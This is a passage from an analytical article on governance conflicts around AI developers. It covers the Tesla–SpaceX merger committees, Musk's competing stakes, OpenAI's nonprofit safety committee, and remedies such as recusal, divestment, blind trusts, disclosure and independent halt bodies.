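| Tesla | Robyn Denholm, who leads the committee | Tesla director since 2014 and chair since 2018 |
| Tesla | Kathleen Wilson-Thompson | Tesla director since 2018, former head of human resources at Walgreens |
| Tesla | Jack Hartung | Tesla director since June 2025, former finance chief of the restaurant chain Chipotle |
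| SpaceX | Roelof Botha | Venture investor at Sequoia Capital, former finance chief of PayPal |
| SpaceX | Randy Glein | Co-founder of the venture firm DFJ Growth |

According to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report, none of the five directors negotiating the possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla has a financial interest in the deal that would disqualify them, but all have longstanding ties to Musk. Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* describes their careers. Botha worked at PayPal, which grew partly out of a company Musk founded. Denholm was already a Tesla director when it bought SolarCity, and the judge in the case over Musk's pay found that most of her wealth came from serving on Tesla's board. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, voted against her re-election on 3 December because it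 thought she was too close to Musk, according to The Business Times' *Tesla chair steers clear of SpaceX deal at annual meeting*. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for her, and she was re-elected.

Musk has stayed out of the committees' talks, at least formally. On a call with investors, he complained that this was an "odd kabuki dance", according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). He also told them that he favoured a merger. The Standard reported that this had alarmed some people involved, one of whom said it had created a "mess". The directors negotiating for Tesla now know what their chief executive wants, which was also a complaint of critics of the SolarCity deal. One of the Financial Times' sources thought it naive to believe that anyone could conceive and carry out the merger without him.

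The committees are an improvement on 2016, when Tesla had none. Tesla's committee has its own bank, Evercore, which also advised Tesla on SolarCity. The fear of lawsuits may help too. Musk said in November that he could not force shareholders into a merger that was bad for them because he would "obviously get sued", according to Freedom Bunker's *Meet The Five Insiders Negotiating A $3.5 Trillion Tesla-SpaceX Mega-Merger Deal* (2026). That threat is weaker in Texas than it was in Delaware. Texas lets a company ask a court at the start of a deal to rule that its committee is independent. A challenger then needs new facts to dispute that ruling. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia University, told Reuters that nobody knows how Texas courts will treat a case like this.

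Tesla's shareholders have a stronger protection in their vote, because owners of half of all its shares must approve. Musk holds about 15 percent, so if he votes his shares, he needs another 35 percent, or about two in every five shares that other people own. Not voting in effect counts as a no. This is a real hurdle, since owners of only 32 percent of Tesla's shares backed the 2025 proposal to invest in xAI. The companies could raise it by excluding Musk's votes, but neither has announced that it will.

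A merger would end the conflict between Tesla and SpaceX. If the companies merged at October's market values, Musk would own about a third of the combined company and would gain nothing by halting a project at Tesla so that SpaceX could finish it. Tesla's other shareholders would keep their share of the project whichever business did the work.

If SpaceX paid for Tesla with its one-vote shares, Musk would keep roughly 73 percent of the votes in the merged company, and Tesla's other shareholders could no longer outvote him. They would lose the power they have in principle today to replace directors who refused to stop a dangerous robot or driving system. The merger might also end the xAI suit, since shareholders who exchange their shares in a merger generally lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf.

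A merger would not change Anthropic's position, because the merged company would still be both its rival and its landlord. If Musk cancelled the leases to slow Anthropic down, a court would treat it as an ordinary business decision rather than a conflict of interest, because he and the other shareholders would gain or lose in proportion to their shares. Anthropic would have only its contract and antitrust law to protect it.

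The committees could also choose a joint venture or supply agreements instead of a merger. That would leave Musk's stakes unequal and create more shared projects that those stakes could distort.

### A director on both boards

Besides Musk, the leaders of both companies include Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture investor who is a director of Tesla and SpaceX and chairs SpaceX's committee on pay and board nominations, according to International Business Times. He is not on either merger committee.

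Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, forbids a person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies, even without proof of harm. Whether the ban applies to Musk and Ehrenpreis depends on how much Tesla and SpaceX compete. One exemption covers pairs in which either company's competing sales are below 2 percent of its total sales. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was about $95 billion, so it could sell nearly $2 billion of products in competition with SpaceX before losing the exemption. Tesla sells cars and batteries, and SpaceX sells neither, so Tesla's competing sales are probably far below that limit. If both companies began selling AI agents to businesses on a large scale, the ban could apply, and each man would then have a year to give up one of his positions.

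Even then, the ban would not help much with pauses. It does not apply to ownership, so Musk could leave Tesla's board and keep every share. It also does not cover relationships with suppliers and customers, such as the lease that is Musk's most important tie to Anthropic.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and OpenAI said this would remove a potential conflict as Tesla did more work on AI. His departure protected OpenAI's secrets from a competitor, but he also lost his say over its safety.

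### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has something that Tesla and SpaceX lack, a body with formal power to stop a release over its chief executive's objection. It owes this partly to its origins as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to block its reorganisation. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on terms that include these:

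- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and can require safeguards. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

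The last of these reverses the usual duty. Shareholders at most companies can complain if directors give up profits for the public's sake, but at OpenAI the attorneys general could complain if directors refused a safety halt to protect profits.

Altman was one of the committee's first members when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee is formally independent of Altman, but less so in practice. He is a director of the foundation, and at the time of the agreement every committee member except Kolter also sat with him on the company's board. The committee learns about new models largely from people who work for him.

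The foundation also has money at stake. Its 26 percent of OpenAI would be worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. A pause that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation $22 billion, more than seven times what it would cost Brockman. The foundation spends its money on charity, so the committee's members would not get richer by refusing a halt, but they might still hesitate to shrink the charity's funds.

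The best evidence of how such a power works under strain comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its full authority to dismiss Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A committee that blocked a release might face similar pressure, particularly from employees who own shares. But blocking one model is a much smaller step than firing the chief executive, and the committee could now point to a written agreement with two states.

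The agreement is less clear about training. It expressly mentions stopping a release, but OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 happened before release, while models were running inside the company. The committee's general power to require safeguards also covers development, so the committee could perhaps order a training run to stop. There is no public record of the committee doing this or overruling Altman on anything.

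### Which remedies would help

*Recusal* is the simplest remedy. It suits decisions that come up rarely and that someone else is competent to make. But a chief executive who steps aside may still influence the decision, because the people making it know who runs the company. Altman left the final approval of the 2024 Helion agreement to others after recommending the deal. Recusal also becomes unworkable as companies overlap more. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, was on Apple's board and stepped out of discussions about the iPhone. He resigned from Apple's board in 2009, when Google's plans would have kept him out of more of its meetings.

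Boards could let anyone halt a model that looked dangerous, whatever they owned, but let only people without outside stakes refuse a halt or decide when to end it. This would address the more dangerous error, failing to stop. It would leave Tesla's shareholders exposed to a halt that served SpaceX, but only until directors without a conflict had reviewed it, which might take a few days.

*Divestment*, or selling one of the holdings, removes the conflict but is expensive. US government officials who sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the tax on their gains, but company executives can't, and a sale of Musk's Tesla shares would probably lower the price for all shareholders. Divestment could also make a race more dangerous, because a stake in a rival makes racing less attractive. That is a good argument for keeping a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but Musk has no known stake in either.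 Tesla and SpaceX aren't racing each other to build the most capable model, so little would be lost if he sold his stake in one of them.

Selling SpaceX shares would reduce Musk's conflict only if he gave up votes along with the money. He agreed not to sell any for 366 days after the listing, until June 2027. After that, Bebchuk and Kastiel warn, he could cash out much of his stake without loosening his control. The share figures given earlier imply that he could sell down to about 2.5 percent of the company and still hold a majority of the ten-vote shares, which elect most of the board. He would then be the small-stake controller their earlier work describes.

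A *blind trust* avoids a forced sale. An independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the owner what they are. This works for a politician with a portfolio of ordinary shares, which the trustee can sell and replace. But Musk would know that his trust held SpaceX, and Altman would know that his held Helion, which is private and hard to sell. A trust makes more sense for Altman's hundreds of smaller investments, because after some years of sales he would no longer know which companies he owned. A trustee could also take over his votes and his dealings with Helion, so he could no longer ask others to invest in it, though he would still profit if they did.

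*Disclosure* also takes little effort, and companies could extend it to halts, which the federal rule on related-party transactions does not cover. But disclosing a conflict can make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive gave higher figures than those who did not have to, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for this.

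Disclosure works better when the audience is expert and can act on it. A list of Altman's holdings would be more useful to OpenAI's safety committee than to the public. Companies could also publish their reasons for each halt and for rejecting each serious proposal to halt. Publishing the rejections would be more valuable, because they currently tend to go unrecorded.

An *independent body* that decides on halts comes closest to a decision-maker with the same evidence as the executive and no money in any of the companies. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can overrule Boeing and the airlines on whether a plane may fly, and in March 2019 it grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. But the agency had left much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees, and it acted only after most other countries had grounded the plane. An outside body for AI would also depend on developers for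 information. It would suffer none of the losses from a halt, so it might order halts too often.

Dependence on developers' information is easier to reduce than excessive caution. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could report directly to whoever decides on a halt. Excessive caution does real harm, but a body that must give reasons and review each halt every few weeks could correct it fairly quickly, whereas failing to halt when necessary could cause harm too large to undo.

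The harder problem is finding someone who can impose such a body. OpenAI's committee exists in its present form because two states had leverage over a charity, and nobody has comparable leverage over SpaceX. Its shareholders can't force it to create a safety committee. To put a proposal to a vote, they must own 3 percent of the voting shares and canvass holders of 67 percent of the votes. Musk could defeat the proposal anyway, so only he or a new law could create a committee.

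Anthropic could address part of the problem in its leases with SpaceX. It could ask for a clause that lets SpaceX cut off computing power on less than 90 days' notice only if an outside evaluator confirms a serious danger, and otherwise requires a year's notice. This would let Musk act faster in a real emergency than he can now, and make it harder for him to cut Anthropic off just to help Grok.
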